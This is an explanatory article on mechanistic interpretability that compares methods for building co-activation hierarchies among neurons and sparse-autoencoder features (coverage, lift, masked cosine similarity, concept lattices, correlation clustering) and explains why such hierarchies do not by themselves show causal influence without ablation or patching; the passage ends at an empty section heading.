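# Using co-activation hierarchies to infer causal structure among hidden units

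## What is a co-activation hierarchy, and what would make it causal?

A co-activation hierarchy orders the units of a trained neural network by how often they are active together. A unit is any component whose activity researchers can record, such as a single neuron. If unit A is active almost whenever unit B is, but B is active only some of the time that A is, then A goes above B as its parent. Repeating the comparison over many pairs gives something like a family tree, with units that are active often near the top and units that are active more rarely near the bottom. This ordering comes entirely from recordings, so showing that it also describes how the network computes, and that changing a parent would change its children, requires separate evidence.

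The subject belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which studies a network's internal computations as well as its inputs and outputs. The field exists because people specify how a network learns but not what it learns (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Training produces a very large collection of unlabeled numbers.

### Units, layers and the forward pass

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of arithmetic. Each layer takes numbers from earlier layers, combines them using weights (numbers that training has fixed), and passes on the result. One complete run from input to output is called a forward pass. The components between the input and the output are called hidden units, though anyone who has the model can inspect them. Anthropic's *decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record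 every neuron in a network at once, silence or stimulate any of them, and try any input.

Much of the work on hierarchies concerns language models of the transformer type. Such a model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for every possible next token, as *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) sets out. It first converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers), the token's embedding. From there on the model keeps a running total for each token position, the residual stream, and every layer adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, since it does no processing itself and all layers communicate through it. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the stream after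 layer *n* is

h(n) = h(0) + [a(1) + m(1)] + … + [a(n) + m(n)]

where h(0) is the embedding, a(k) is what the attention part of layer k adds, and m(k) is what its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, adds. The attention part consists of several attention heads working in parallel, each of which moves information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately and contains the neurons. A neuron multiplies the stream by one set of weights to get a single number, its activation, and then adds a second vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

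An early neuron can influence another many layers later because the vector it adds stays in the running total, where the later neuron's weights can respond to it. But those weights may be insensitive to the vector, or a layer in between may cancel it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads cancel earlier layers' output by adding its negative.

For many units, "active" means a value above zero. An attention head, however, produces a vector, so a researcher has to reduce it to one number, such as its length, and choose a cut-off. A unit's base rate is the share of tokens on which it is active. To build a co-activation hierarchy, researchers start by running a large body of text through a model and recording every unit in a table with a row for each token and a column for each unit.

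### Why researchers record features as well as neurons

Neurons are the obvious units to put in the table, but many are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. A hierarchy that placed this neuron above a unit for Korean place names would be hard to interpret because the parent has no single meaning.

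The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons, or direction in activation space. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts; it need not have a name in any human language. There is also no special reason to expect the individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one could rotate the whole stream, and the weights that interact with it, without changing the model's behaviour.

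A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that researchers train to find these directions. It works in two steps. The encoder takes an activation vector x from the model and computes a value for each entry in a large dictionary:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

Here W is a table of learned weights, b and c are learned offsets, and ReLU turns every negative number into zero. Most entries come out at zero. The decoder then rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

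x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Each d is the direction for one dictionary entry, and these entries are the SAE's features. Barez and colleagues use "feature" more broadly, for any structure in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept. On the token "dog", for instance, an SAE might give a value of 3 to a feature for animals, 4 to a feature for dogs and zero to nearly every other feature. The decoder would then add 3 times the animal direction to 4 times the dog direction.

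Training penalises both the squared difference between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the feature values. The second penalty favours reconstructions that use few features. The dictionary has to be large for this to work. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion recorded activations from a layer of 512 neurons. For larger models, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical dictionary size of 16 to 128 times the width of the model.

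SAE features are often easier to interpret than neurons, which makes them attractive units for a hierarchy. But the SAE training objective rewards faithful reconstruction with few features and contains no term for what any feature does later in the forward pass. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) therefore classifies SAEs as correlational. Using features instead of neurons gives a researcher columns with clearer labels, but no better evidence about influence.

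### Three readings of "above"

Suppose a model has one unit that is active on words for animals and another that is active on words for dogs. Suppose also that in a text of 10,000 tokens, the animal unit is active on 400, the dog unit on 100, and both on 98. The animal unit covers 98% of the dog unit's active tokens, a share known as activation coverage, while the dog unit covers only about a quarter of the animal unit's. The animal unit therefore goes on top in the hierarchy, but "on top" can mean at least three different things.

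It may mean that the parent stands for a *wider concept*. Dogs are animals, so a unit for animals ought to be active wherever a unit for dogs is. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) compares the relation to inheritance in programming, where a special class has all the properties of the general one. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds the same idea into an SAE by letting the narrow feature be active only if the broad one is, since a vector that encodes "corgi" must also encode "dog". Confirming this reading requires looking at what the two units are active on. The animal unit should be active on cats, cattle and herons, and inactive on furniture. The dog unit should pick out the dogs among the animals, and the test should include awkward cases such as "hot dog". Counting joint activity is not enough, because a unit that is active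 on every noun would also be active wherever the dog unit is. The reading can still be right if the animal unit misses some animals, because an SAE can leave a general feature inactive on some of its own cases, which *A is for Absorption* (2024) calls feature absorption.

A more modest reading is that the two units have *similar activity*. They tend to be active on the same tokens, perhaps with values that rise and fall together. Recordings alone can settle this, because the claim is true if the pattern holds on fresh text from the same kind of source, whatever the units stand for. But similarity is symmetric, so the ordering of the dog and animal units comes only from the difference in their base rates.

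The most consequential reading of a link is *causal influence*, meaning that changing the parent's activity changes the child's. Researchers draw this as an arrow from parent to child, called a causal edge. To confirm it, one has to change the animal unit's activity while keeping the text the same, and see whether the dog unit's activity changes too.

The animal–dog table fits several different networks. In one, an early layer detects that a word concerns an animal, and a later dog unit depends on that result. In another, early units for dogs, cats and horses all feed a later unit for animals, so the child in the hierarchy is a cause of its parent. In a third, both units detect the word "dog" directly from the embedding, and neither affects the other. If the two units are features of the same SAE, only the third arrangement is possible, because the encoder computes both from the same vector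 and neither is an input to the other.

A co-activation hierarchy can also miss causal influence. A unit that suppresses another has a strong causal effect on it, but the two may never be active on the same token.

### Observation and intervention

Observation means running the model as it is and recording what happens. Intervention means forcing some part of the model to a value that it would not have taken, and letting the rest of the forward pass continue from there. Writers on causality mark the difference with the word "do". Mueller and colleagues define the effect of a component z on a measured quantity m, for an input x, as

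m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

where z₁ is the value z takes naturally and z₂ is the value the researcher imposes. In many studies m is something about the model's output, such as the probability of a particular next word. A test of a hierarchy needs m to be the activity of the child. These are different experiments: the animal unit might shift the model's next word a good deal without touching the dog unit.

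The intervention keeps the text constant and directly changes only the animal unit's activation. Comparing tokens where the unit is active with tokens where it is inactive can't replace this, because those tokens also differ in many other ways, most obviously in whether the text mentions an animal.

*Ablation* replaces a unit's activity with zero or another fixed value during the forward pass. If ablating the animal unit lowers the dog unit's activity on the word "dog", the dog unit depends on the animal unit in that context. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) warns that using zero typically takes a network outside the range of states it encountered in training, so a large effect may partly reflect that unfamiliar state. Common alternatives are the unit's average value or values drawn from other inputs. To ablate SAE features, *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language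 Models* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets the chosen features to zero and then replaces the model's own activations with the decoder's output. The rest of the forward pass runs on a reconstruction, including its errors, so a fair comparison is with a run on the unaltered reconstruction.

*Amplification*, the opposite of ablation, raises a unit's activity. Deng and colleagues raise each feature by a chosen proportion of the highest value they had recorded for it. Amplifying a parent tests whether more of it produces more of the child, rather than whether the child needs it. A large increase can create a state that no real text would produce, so any report of the result should include the size of the increase.

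*Activation patching* takes the replacement value from another forward pass. A researcher runs the model on "The dog slept by the door" and "The lamp stood by the door", copies the animal unit's value from the second run into the first, and checks the dog unit. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) stresses that the direction of copying determines what is tested. Copying in this direction tests whether the animal unit's normal value is necessary, while copying from the dog sentence into the lamp sentence tests whether it is sufficient. For a broad parent, the sufficiency test will often fail even if the causal edge is real. The animal unit is just as active on "cat", where the dog unit is not, so it can hardly be enough to switch the dog unit on.

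Patching can also isolate a single link. Replacing a unit's value changes what every later component receives from it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) distinguishes this from patching one edge, where only one recipient gets the substituted value and the others get the original. Patching the edge from a parent to a child therefore excludes any effect the parent has on the child through a third unit.

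### The cost of testing every pair

Once an SAE exists, recording takes little compute, because one forward pass gives the activity of every unit on every token of a text. Interventions generally require a separate forward pass for each unit tested, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so the number of passes grows with the number of units. The SAEs that Deng and colleagues used on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, have 16,384 features in each layer. Recording 1,000 short texts takes 1,000 forward passes, while ablating each feature of one layer in turn on the same texts takes more than 16 million. Each ablation pass shows the effect on all later units at once, but isolating individual links means testing pairs of features, and there are about 268 million pairs between just two layers.

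Even that leaves out joint effects. Either of two parent units may be enough to keep a child unit active, so ablating only one changes nothing. Detecting this requires ablating units together, and there are far too many possible groups to test them all. Gradients, which measure how sensitive one quantity is to a small change in another, approximate the effect of an ablation and are faster to compute. Zhang and colleagues recommend using them for screening before finer interventions.

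A co-activation hierarchy would be another shortcut, and it uses data that researchers often already have. If it is used to shortlist pairs for testing, it only has to do better than picking pairs at random or by base rate. But someone who wants to silence a parent's children by switching off the parent, without testing each child, needs the arrows to be right. When does a parent-child link found from recorded activity alone give good reason to expect that changing the parent will change the child?

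## How is a hierarchy built from conditional activation?

A parent-child link of this kind means that the parent is active on most of the tokens where the child is active. The shape of the hierarchy depends on how the researcher defines "active" and "most", and on how they handle conflicting links.

The rule is older than its use on neural networks. In 1999 Sanderson and Croft, in *Deriving concept hierarchies from text*, used it to arrange search terms in menus. For each query they took the 500 best-matching documents. They placed a term x above a term y if every document containing y also contained x, but not the other way round, and called this relation subsumption:

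P(x | y) = 1 and P(y | x) < 1

P(x | y) is the share of documents containing y that also contain x. Many pairs narrowly failed the requirement that P(x | y) = 1 because y appeared in a few documents without x, so they relaxed it to P(x | y) ≥ 0.8, a threshold they chose by informally inspecting pairs. For a query about electric cars, they found the terms under "pollution" promising, but "safety" and "energy" a less sensible pair. If we replace documents with tokens and terms with units, P(x | y) becomes activation coverage.

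### From a table of activity to a graph

A researcher first chooses an activity threshold, often zero, and turns the table of recordings into a table X by replacing each value with 1 if it exceeds the threshold and 0 if it doesn't. Each off-diagonal entry of the matrix product XᵀX is the number of tokens on which two units are both active, and each diagonal entry is the number of tokens on which a single unit is active.

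Suppose that in 10,000 tokens, unit A is active on 1,000, unit B on 100, and both on 95. Then

coverage of B by A = 95 / 100 = 0.95

coverage of A by B = 95 / 1,000 = 0.095

If the two units were unrelated, A would be active on about 10% of B's tokens, the same rate as on any others, for a coverage of 0.10. The actual coverage is 0.95. A cut-off of 0.9 keeps the link from A down to B and rejects the reverse.

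Both fractions have the same numerator, so their ratio depends only on the two units' counts (here 10 to 1), not on the size of the overlap. When only one direction passes the cut-off, the parent is therefore always the unit that is active on more tokens.

Sometimes both directions pass the threshold. Suppose another unit is active on 1,020 tokens and shares 980 of them with A. It is active on 0.98 of A's tokens, and A is active on 0.96 of its tokens. Drawing both arrows would create a loop, so the usual solution is to merge the two units into one node. The same thing can happen under Sanderson and Croft's relaxed rule, since two terms can each appear in 90% of the other's documents. They put the term that appeared in more documents on top.

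The last step, called transitive reduction, removes links that a longer path already implies. Suppose unit F is active on 40 tokens, with B active on all 40 and A on 38 of them. B then covers all of F and A covers 0.95 of it, so the graph has links from A to B, B to F and A to F. The direct link from A to F is removed because A already reaches F through B. This makes a large graph readable, but it isn't evidence about whether A influences F directly inside the network.

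### Parents by base rate alone

A unit D that is active on 9,200 of the 10,000 tokens can pass the 0.9 cut-off for coverage of B even if the two are unrelated. By chance alone, D will be active on about 92 of B's 100 tokens, which is a coverage of 0.92. Roughly four in five of the dictionary's units that have 100 active tokens and no relation to D would end up under it in the same way.

One correction is to divide coverage by the parent's base rate, a quantity known as lift:

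lift = P(A | B) / P(A)

The lift is 9.5 for A and B, and 1 for D and B. Lift is the same in both directions, so it can be used to filter links but not to decide which unit is the parent. It is also always low for general units. Even if D were active whenever B is, their lift would be only 1/0.92, or about 1.09. Requiring a lift of at least 2 would rule out every parent that is active on more than half of the tokens, regardless of what it represents.

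Sanderson and Croft dealt with the same problem by filtering terms before they counted anything. Apart from terms taken from the expanded query, they kept a term only if at least a tenth of its occurrences in the whole collection fell within the retrieved documents, which excludes words that are common everywhere. The equivalent for units would be to drop any unit that is about as active on general text as on the text under study.

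Correcting for base rates does not remove every empty parent, though. In an SAE for GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues examined a feature that was active on 20% of test tokens but had no meaning they could find. It nevertheless had perfect coverage of most of the less active features that they could interpret. They attributed this to its dense activation, but a base rate of 20% would give a coverage of only 0.20 by chance. Perfect coverage means a lift of 5, so this feature would pass a filter that removes D.

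Rare units can also be placed under a parent by chance. If a unit is active on only two of the 10,000 tokens, the chance that A happens to be active on both is 1 in 100, so about ten of every 1,000 such units would fall under A by accident, each with a coverage of 1. Requiring a minimum number of active tokens for the child prevents most of these errors. The coverage of B by A is uncertain even though B is active on 100 tokens. If those tokens were independent draws, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.89 to 0.98, which includes the cut-off. The real uncertainty is larger because neighbouring tokens in a text resemble each other.

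### Chains that break

With a cut-off of exactly 1, coverage behaves like set inclusion, so if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. With any lower cut-off, this can fail. B has five tokens on which A is inactive. Suppose C is active on exactly those five. B covers C completely and A covers 0.95 of B, so both links pass the 0.9 cut-off even though A and C are never active together.

How badly a chain can fail depends on how rare the lowest unit is. In the worst case, all of B's tokens outside A belong to C, which gives

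P(A | C) ≥ P(B | C) − [1 − P(A | B)] × (B's count / C's count)

For C, with 5 tokens, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.05 × 100/5 = 0, so the inequality guarantees nothing. If C had 50 tokens, all within B, the right-hand side would be 0.9. Each step down to a much rarer unit therefore weakens what a chain implies about the units at its two ends.

Transitive reduction hides whether two units connected through a third were also linked directly. In the reduced graph, F and C both sit below B, which sits below A. The reduction removed a direct link from A to F as redundant, but A and C never had one. The graph looks the same in both cases, so anyone who wants to know whether A is above C has to go back to the counts.

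Sanderson and Croft did not require transitivity either, because it may not hold for the meanings of terms. In an example they borrow, Captain Ahab is a ship's captain and a ship's captain is a profession, but how Captain Ahab relates to "profession" is less clear.

### Masked cosine similarity

Once the table contains only ones and zeros, a barely active unit counts as much as a strongly active one. For example, one feature in a study by Cao and colleagues was active mainly on words about time, such as "today" and "morning", but also had low values on "Republican" and "Democrat". A feature for those political words had perfect coverage, so it became a child of the time feature.

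*Masked cosine similarity* uses the activation values themselves. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers agree in their proportions, and "masked" means that the calculation uses only the tokens on which one chosen unit is active. Writing a and b for the values of A and B, the similarity on B's tokens is

s(B) = Σab / (√Σa² × √Σb²)

where each sum runs over the tokens on which B is active. The original version makes this calculation twice, once on A's tokens and once on B's, and takes the larger result. That number is the same whichever unit one starts from, so it has no direction. The directed variant uses only the tokens of the candidate child.

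Suppose B is active on three tokens, with values 4, 4 and 2. If A's values on those tokens are 2, 2 and 0, their cosine similarity is 0.94. If A's values are 2, 0 and 2, it is 0.71. Coverage is two thirds in both cases, but cosine similarity is lower when A misses a token on which B is strong.

Cosine similarity does not solve the problem of weak parents because it ignores overall scale. A parent whose activation is always one-twentieth of the child's on the child's tokens still scores 1. Some versions multiply the score by the child's highest activation divided by the parent's highest activation. This lowers the score of children that never become very active, but both maxima are taken over the whole text, so the factor is the same whether the parent is strong or weak on the child's tokens.

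A binary version of the formula replaces the activations with ones and zeros. On B's tokens, b is then always 1, so the formula reduces to the square root of activation coverage. For our A and B it gives √0.95, or 0.975. The binary directed version therefore ranks pairs exactly as coverage does, but its scores are generally higher, so a cut-off of 0.6 corresponds to a coverage of only 0.36.

Cao and colleagues compared four versions of the measure, using binary or actual values, with and without scaling. For each parent-child pair, they trained a linear classifier to detect the child's concept in the model's activations. They then counted how often both units' directions were among the five feature directions closest to the classifier's. The unscaled binary version did best at every level of sparsity, and the scaled version with actual values did worst. This ranking may not hold for other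 SAEs, because they tested only SAEs of their own design, in which a child can be active only if its assigned parent is. The assigned pairs therefore have perfect binary coverage by construction.

### Feature families

Coverage and masked cosine similarity score one pair at a time. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) looks for larger groups called feature families, each with a high-base-rate parent and several less active children within one SAE. Each row of the data is the abstract of a scientific paper instead of a token, with about 272,000 abstracts from astronomy and 153,000 from machine learning. A commercial embedding model turned each abstract into a single vector, and the SAEs were trained on those vectors.

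They first discarded features that a language model could not describe well enough to predict on new abstracts. For the rest, they counted how often each pair was active together and divided that count by the base frequency of one of the two features. Each pair thus has two values, which for our A and B would be 0.95 and 0.095. They set all values below 0.1 to zero. That cut-off is far lower than the others in this section, but only 16 of the 3,072 features in their smallest SAE are active on each abstract, so the average base rate is about 0.5%. A value of 0.1 is therefore about twenty times what chance would produce for an average feature, but no more than chance for a feature that is active on a tenth of the abstracts.

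Next they built a *maximum spanning tree*, which joins the features using the strongest links available without forming a loop. In the triangle of A, B and F, with values of 0.95 for A–B, 1 for B–F and 0.95 for A–F, one of the two weaker links must be dropped, and the method has no rule for choosing which. If A–F is dropped, the result is the same chain as before. If A–B is dropped, A and B are connected only through F, although A covers 0.95 of B directly.

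The tree can also discard good links when several parents share several children. A unit for France and a unit for money might each cover the units for "franc" and "centime". Those four links form a loop, so the tree must drop one, even if all four are strong.

O'Neill and colleagues then pointed every remaining link from the feature with the higher base rate to the one with the lower. They grouped each feature that had nothing above it with everything below it, and called the group a family. They then removed the parents and rebuilt the tree, for three rounds in all, to find smaller families within larger ones. When two families shared more than 60% of their combined members, the researchers kept only one.

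The typical family had five to seven features. If a family is a real hierarchy, the children should appear with the parent much more often than with each other. In the two smaller astronomy SAEs, they appeared with the parent about 11 times as often. In machine learning, the ratio was between 2 and 4 for the smaller SAEs and only 1.2 for the largest, which makes those families look more like clusters of features that all occur together. We should expect some excess anyway, because the method selects children for appearing with their parent. O'Neill and colleagues judged between 23% and 41% of features to belong to a family that was clearly interpretable as a whole.

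### Concept lattices

*Formal concept analysis* is a branch of mathematics that finds all the groupings in a table of objects and attributes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, apply it to SAEs, with inputs as the objects and units as the attributes. It needs no cut-off and does not have to choose between parents. A small table with five tokens and four units shows how it works:

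| Token | Noun unit | Animal unit | Pet unit | Bird unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | active | active | active | – |
| cat | active | active | active | – |
| parrot | active | active | active | active |
| heron | active | active | – | active |
| lamp | active | – | – | – |

Pick any set of tokens and list the units that are active on all of them. Then go back and list all the tokens on which every one of those units is active. Starting with "dog" and "parrot":

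{dog, parrot} → {noun, animal, pet} → {dog, cat, parrot}

The round trip has added "cat", because every unit that is active on both "dog" and "parrot" is also active on "cat". Repeating the trip changes nothing. This operation, called closure, gives the smallest group that contains the original tokens and consists of exactly the tokens on which all the units in some set are active. A closed group of tokens and its matching set of units form a *formal concept*, whether or not the group means anything to people.

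This table has five formal concepts:

| Tokens | Units active on all of them |
|---|---|
| dog, cat, parrot, heron, lamp | noun |
| dog, cat, parrot, heron | noun, animal |
| dog, cat, parrot | noun, animal, pet |
| parrot, heron | noun, animal, bird |
| parrot | noun, animal, pet, bird |

One formal concept sits above another if its tokens include all of the other's. This ordering makes the collection a *lattice*, in which any two members have a nearest common point below them, the meet, and a nearest common point above them, the join. The meet of the pet and bird groups contains the only token they share, "parrot". Their join contains every token on which both of their shared units, noun and animal, are active. The parrot group keeps both of its parents, and it corresponds to the combination of the pet and bird units rather than to any single unit. The noun unit sits at the top because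 it is active on every token. D would not sit above B in an exact lattice, since it is inactive on about 8 of B's 100 tokens.

The lattice is sensitive to single entries, however. If the animal unit misses "parrot", it is no longer above the pet unit or the bird unit, since both are active on a token where it is inactive. Recomputing the closures then gives eight formal concepts instead of five, including one with no tokens. Real recordings contain many such misses. The lattice can also become enormous, because *d* units allow up to 2ᵈ formal concepts.

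A lattice also doesn't have to follow the meaning of its inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on points from twelve overlapping clusters in a plane, whose labels contained no hierarchy. The units that were active on every point in an inner cluster were also jointly active on 92–95% of the points in its outward neighbour, while the units that were active on every point in the outer cluster were jointly active on only 70–73% of the points in the inner one. This hierarchy arose solely from where the clusters lay and how the SAEs drew boundaries around them.

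### Choices that change the result

For SAEs of Gemma 2 2B, Zhang and colleagues replaced exact inclusion with a rule that tolerates misses. Each unit gets one parent, the least active unit that covers at least 70% of its tokens. Set beside the other methods, this gives:

| Method | Rows | Cut-off for a link | Weak activations | Parents per child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term subsumption (Sanderson and Croft) | Retrieved documents | 0.8 | Do not arise | One or several |
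| Activation coverage | Tokens | Chosen by the researcher | Count in full | One or several |
| Directed masked cosine similarity | Tokens | Chosen by the researcher | Count for less if other values are higher | One or several |
| Feature families (O'Neill and colleagues) | Paper abstracts | 0.1 | Count in full | One or several, but no loops |
| Exact concept lattice | Any inputs | 1 | Count in full | One or several |
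| Least active parent (Zhang and colleagues) | Tokens | 0.7 | Count in full | One |

The activity threshold can matter as much as the link cut-off. Suppose that A is below a tenth of its maximum on 30 of the 95 tokens that A and B share. If we count A as active only above that level and keep B's threshold the same, coverage falls from 0.95 to 0.65 and the link disappears at every cut-off in the table from 0.7 upwards. Raising the parent's threshold cannot raise coverage, but raising the child's can raise or lower it, depending on whether the parent was active on the tokens that drop out.

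The same cut-off for a link can give different results in different SAEs. Across the Gemma SAEs, Zhang and colleagues report that coverage of a child by its parent rises from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 as the SAEs allow more features to be active at once. The 0.7 rule would miss the relation in the sparsest SAE and find it in the others.

The choice of text changes the base rates and therefore the hierarchy. An animal unit that is active on 4% of tokens in general text might be active on half of the tokens in a veterinary manual. It would then be active, by chance, on about half of the tokens that activate any unrelated unit. A narrow sample can also reduce ambiguity. Sanderson and Croft worked with the results of a single query partly because an ambiguous word is likely to have only one sense there. Similarly, a neuron that is active on both Korean text and HTTP requests would seem to respond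 only to Korean text in a sample of Korean novels. The resulting hierarchy would be easier to read, but it would hold only for Korean novels.

Allowing several parents keeps more of the information in the counts, but the graph is harder to draw, and a dense unit can be placed above almost every other unit. Choosing only the least active parent is meant to avoid this. In the 10,000-token example, A and D both cover B, and the rule picks A because A is active on 1,000 tokens and D on 9,200. The rule works only when a narrow parent exists. On 168,964 tokens from a spelling task, Zhang and colleagues found that 87% of children still had a wide parent, meaning one active on at least 1% of all tokens.

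## How is a hierarchy built from correlations?

Researchers can also build a hierarchy by measuring how similar units are, without making any unit the parent of another. They group the most similar units, then merge those groups into larger ones until one group contains every unit. The result is a tree of nested clusters, with the units at the bottom and a group at each point where branches meet.

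The usual measure of similarity is the Pearson correlation:

r = average of (a − ā)(b − b̄) / (SD of a × SD of b)

Here a and b are the two units' activations on the same token, ā and b̄ are their averages over all tokens, and SD is the standard deviation. The correlation r is 1 if the units rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. Like lift, r stays the same if the two units are swapped.

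If the activity table contains only ones and zeros, r is the phi coefficient. For the animal and dog units in the first example, phi is 0.48. Perfect coverage would raise it only to 0.49, because phi can reach 1 only if both units are active on exactly the same tokens. Units A and B from the last section have a coverage of 0.95 but a phi of 0.28. A large difference in base rates lowers a pair's correlation, but we use that same difference to choose the parent when we measure coverage.

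### Clustering four units

*Agglomerative clustering* begins with each unit in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Suppose that four units have these correlations:

| | Animal | Dog | Price | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Dog | 0.48 | 1 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Price | 0.10 | 0.06 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Currency | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.70 | 1 |

A simple measure of distance is 1 − r. The price and currency units are closest, at 0.30, so they merge first. A common rule called average linkage defines the distance between two clusters as the mean distance over all pairs with one unit in each cluster. The price–currency cluster is 0.94 from the animal unit and 0.96 from the dog unit. The animal and dog units are 0.52 apart, so they merge next. The two pairs merge last, at 0.95, the average of the four distances between them.

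The height of a join is the distance at which the two clusters merged. A height of 0.95 here means that units on one side have an average correlation of 0.05 with units on the other. Cutting the tree at a height of 0.6 gives two pairs, and cutting it at 0.4 also separates the animal unit from the dog unit.

"Above" therefore means a larger and looser group, not a more general unit or an earlier layer. The animal and dog units sit side by side in this tree, even though the animal unit is active on 98% of the tokens that activate the dog unit. The join between them isn't a single component, so a researcher can ablate only the units below it.

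Other rules for comparing clusters change the heights and can change the tree. Single linkage uses the closest pair of units, which would put the last join at 0.90, and complete linkage uses the most distant pair, which would put it at 0.98. All of these rules produce a tree from any set of units, even unrelated ones, so a tree is not evidence that the network has a hierarchy.

Negative correlations require another choice. If one unit is low whenever another is high, their distance is close to 2 under 1 − r, so they merge late. Under 1 − |r|, which ignores the sign, they merge early. The first distance groups units that are active together, and the second groups units that carry similar information, even if one is active when the other is silent.

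### Watanabe's tree of hidden units

An early study of this kind, Watanabe's *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation* (2018), clustered hidden units by their correlations with every input and output of the network, rather than with each other. One network recognised handwritten digits in images of 14 by 14 pixels, so each hidden unit had a list of 196 correlations with pixels and 10 with digits. Watanabe ignored the overall sign of a list, treating two units as having the same role if their lists were the same except that every sign was reversed.

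The tree groups units by what they correlate with, not directly by co-activation, so units with similar lists of correlations may not have similar activity. For example, two units that each have a correlation of 0.5 with the same pixel can have any correlation with each other from −0.5 to 1. Adding more inputs and outputs to the lists narrows that range.

Watanabe built the tree with Ward's method, which merges the two clusters that add least to the total spread of the lists around their cluster averages. The increase is

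[n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (distance between the cluster averages)²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of units in the clusters. With the same distance between averages, merging two clusters of ten units adds ten times as much as merging two single units. A high join under Ward's method may therefore reflect large clusters as well as dissimilar ones. Heights also depend on how the researcher prepares the data: aligning the signs of the lists made Watanabe's trees lower.

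In the digit network, Watanabe examined the tree at 4, 8 and 16 clusters. One of the top four clusters correlated positively with a 6-shaped region of dark pixels and with the output for "6", and negatively with the output for "7". Another was associated with "2" and "6" and split into three smaller clusters. In Watanabe's reading, one of these three mainly affected the outputs for "5" and "6", and another mainly affected the output for "2". The smaller clusters have somewhat different profiles, but they are not special cases of a wider concept, since a 5 is not a kind of 2 or 6.

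A second network predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from 36 months of price data. Its three top clusters correlated similarly with the outputs but differently with the inputs. One was most strongly related to prices one month, one year, two years and three years earlier, another to prices 8, 20 and 32 months earlier, and the third showed little seasonal pattern.

Watanabe calls these correlations "effects", which goes beyond the evidence. A unit that used only the price from a year earlier would also correlate with the prices from two and three years earlier, because the seasons repeat. Because one small cluster in the price network has correlations below 0.2 with all the outputs, Watanabe also concludes that it does not significantly affect the prediction. Ablating the cluster would have tested this conclusion, but Watanabe made no interventions.

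The same research group had earlier clustered units without using their activity. In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) grouped units that had strong connections to similar sets of units in the neighbouring layers. This method uses the network's actual wiring, which correlations do not, but it counts every weight above a threshold equally and ignores which units real inputs activate. Watanabe's later method can be applied to units in any layer, so a single cluster may contain units from distant layers.

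### The co-activation graph

*Towards explaining deep neural networks through graph analysis* (Horta and Mileo, 2019) introduced a graph that connects units across a whole image classifier. *Extracting knowledge from Deep Neural Networks through graph analysis* (Horta, Tiddi and colleagues, 2021) defined the graph formally and tested it on larger networks. The graph's nodes are the neurons in every layer, including the output layer, where each neuron represents a class such as "dog".

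To compute the links, they ran test images through the network and recorded one value per neuron for each image. A convolutional filter produces many values per image because it applies the same weights at many positions, so they averaged them. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between every pair of neurons, both within and across layers. Spearman correlation compares the ranks of the values, so it can be high even if the relation is not a straight line.

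The graph includes only links with a correlation above 0.3, a cut-off chosen by trial so that the graph would stay connected. This removes every negative correlation, so no neuron is linked to one that it reliably suppresses. Units A and B, with a phi of 0.28, would also lose their link if the activation values were ones and zeros. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting graph had 4,012 nodes and 184,144 links, about 2% of all possible pairs.

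As with any correlation, the links have no direction, and two neurons in the same layer can be linked as strongly as an early neuron and an output neuron it feeds.

Horta and colleagues searched the graph for communities, which are groups of nodes more strongly linked to each other than chance would produce. In the CIFAR-10 network, the output classes fell into three communities: deer, dog and horse; frog, bird and cat; and the four vehicles. When the researchers changed a setting to favour larger communities, the two animal groups merged and the vehicles stayed separate. The researchers interpreted this as a semantic hierarchy. The larger groups match the human distinction between animals and vehicles, but the smaller ones put the cat with the frog and the bird instead of with the dog.

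Unlike Watanabe, they also intervened on the networks, removing neurons one at a time in order of their importance in the graph and measuring accuracy. Accuracy fell sharply in all three networks when they began with the neurons of highest PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with strong links to other high-scoring nodes. It stayed stable for longer when they began with the lowest. Ranking neurons by the total strength of their links gave inconsistent results, and in one network the low-ranked neurons mattered more. These tests are evidence that PageRank helps find neurons that matter for accuracy, but they don't test the links themselves, because they didn't measure how removing one neuron changed another's activity.

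### A taxonomy of classes, not of units

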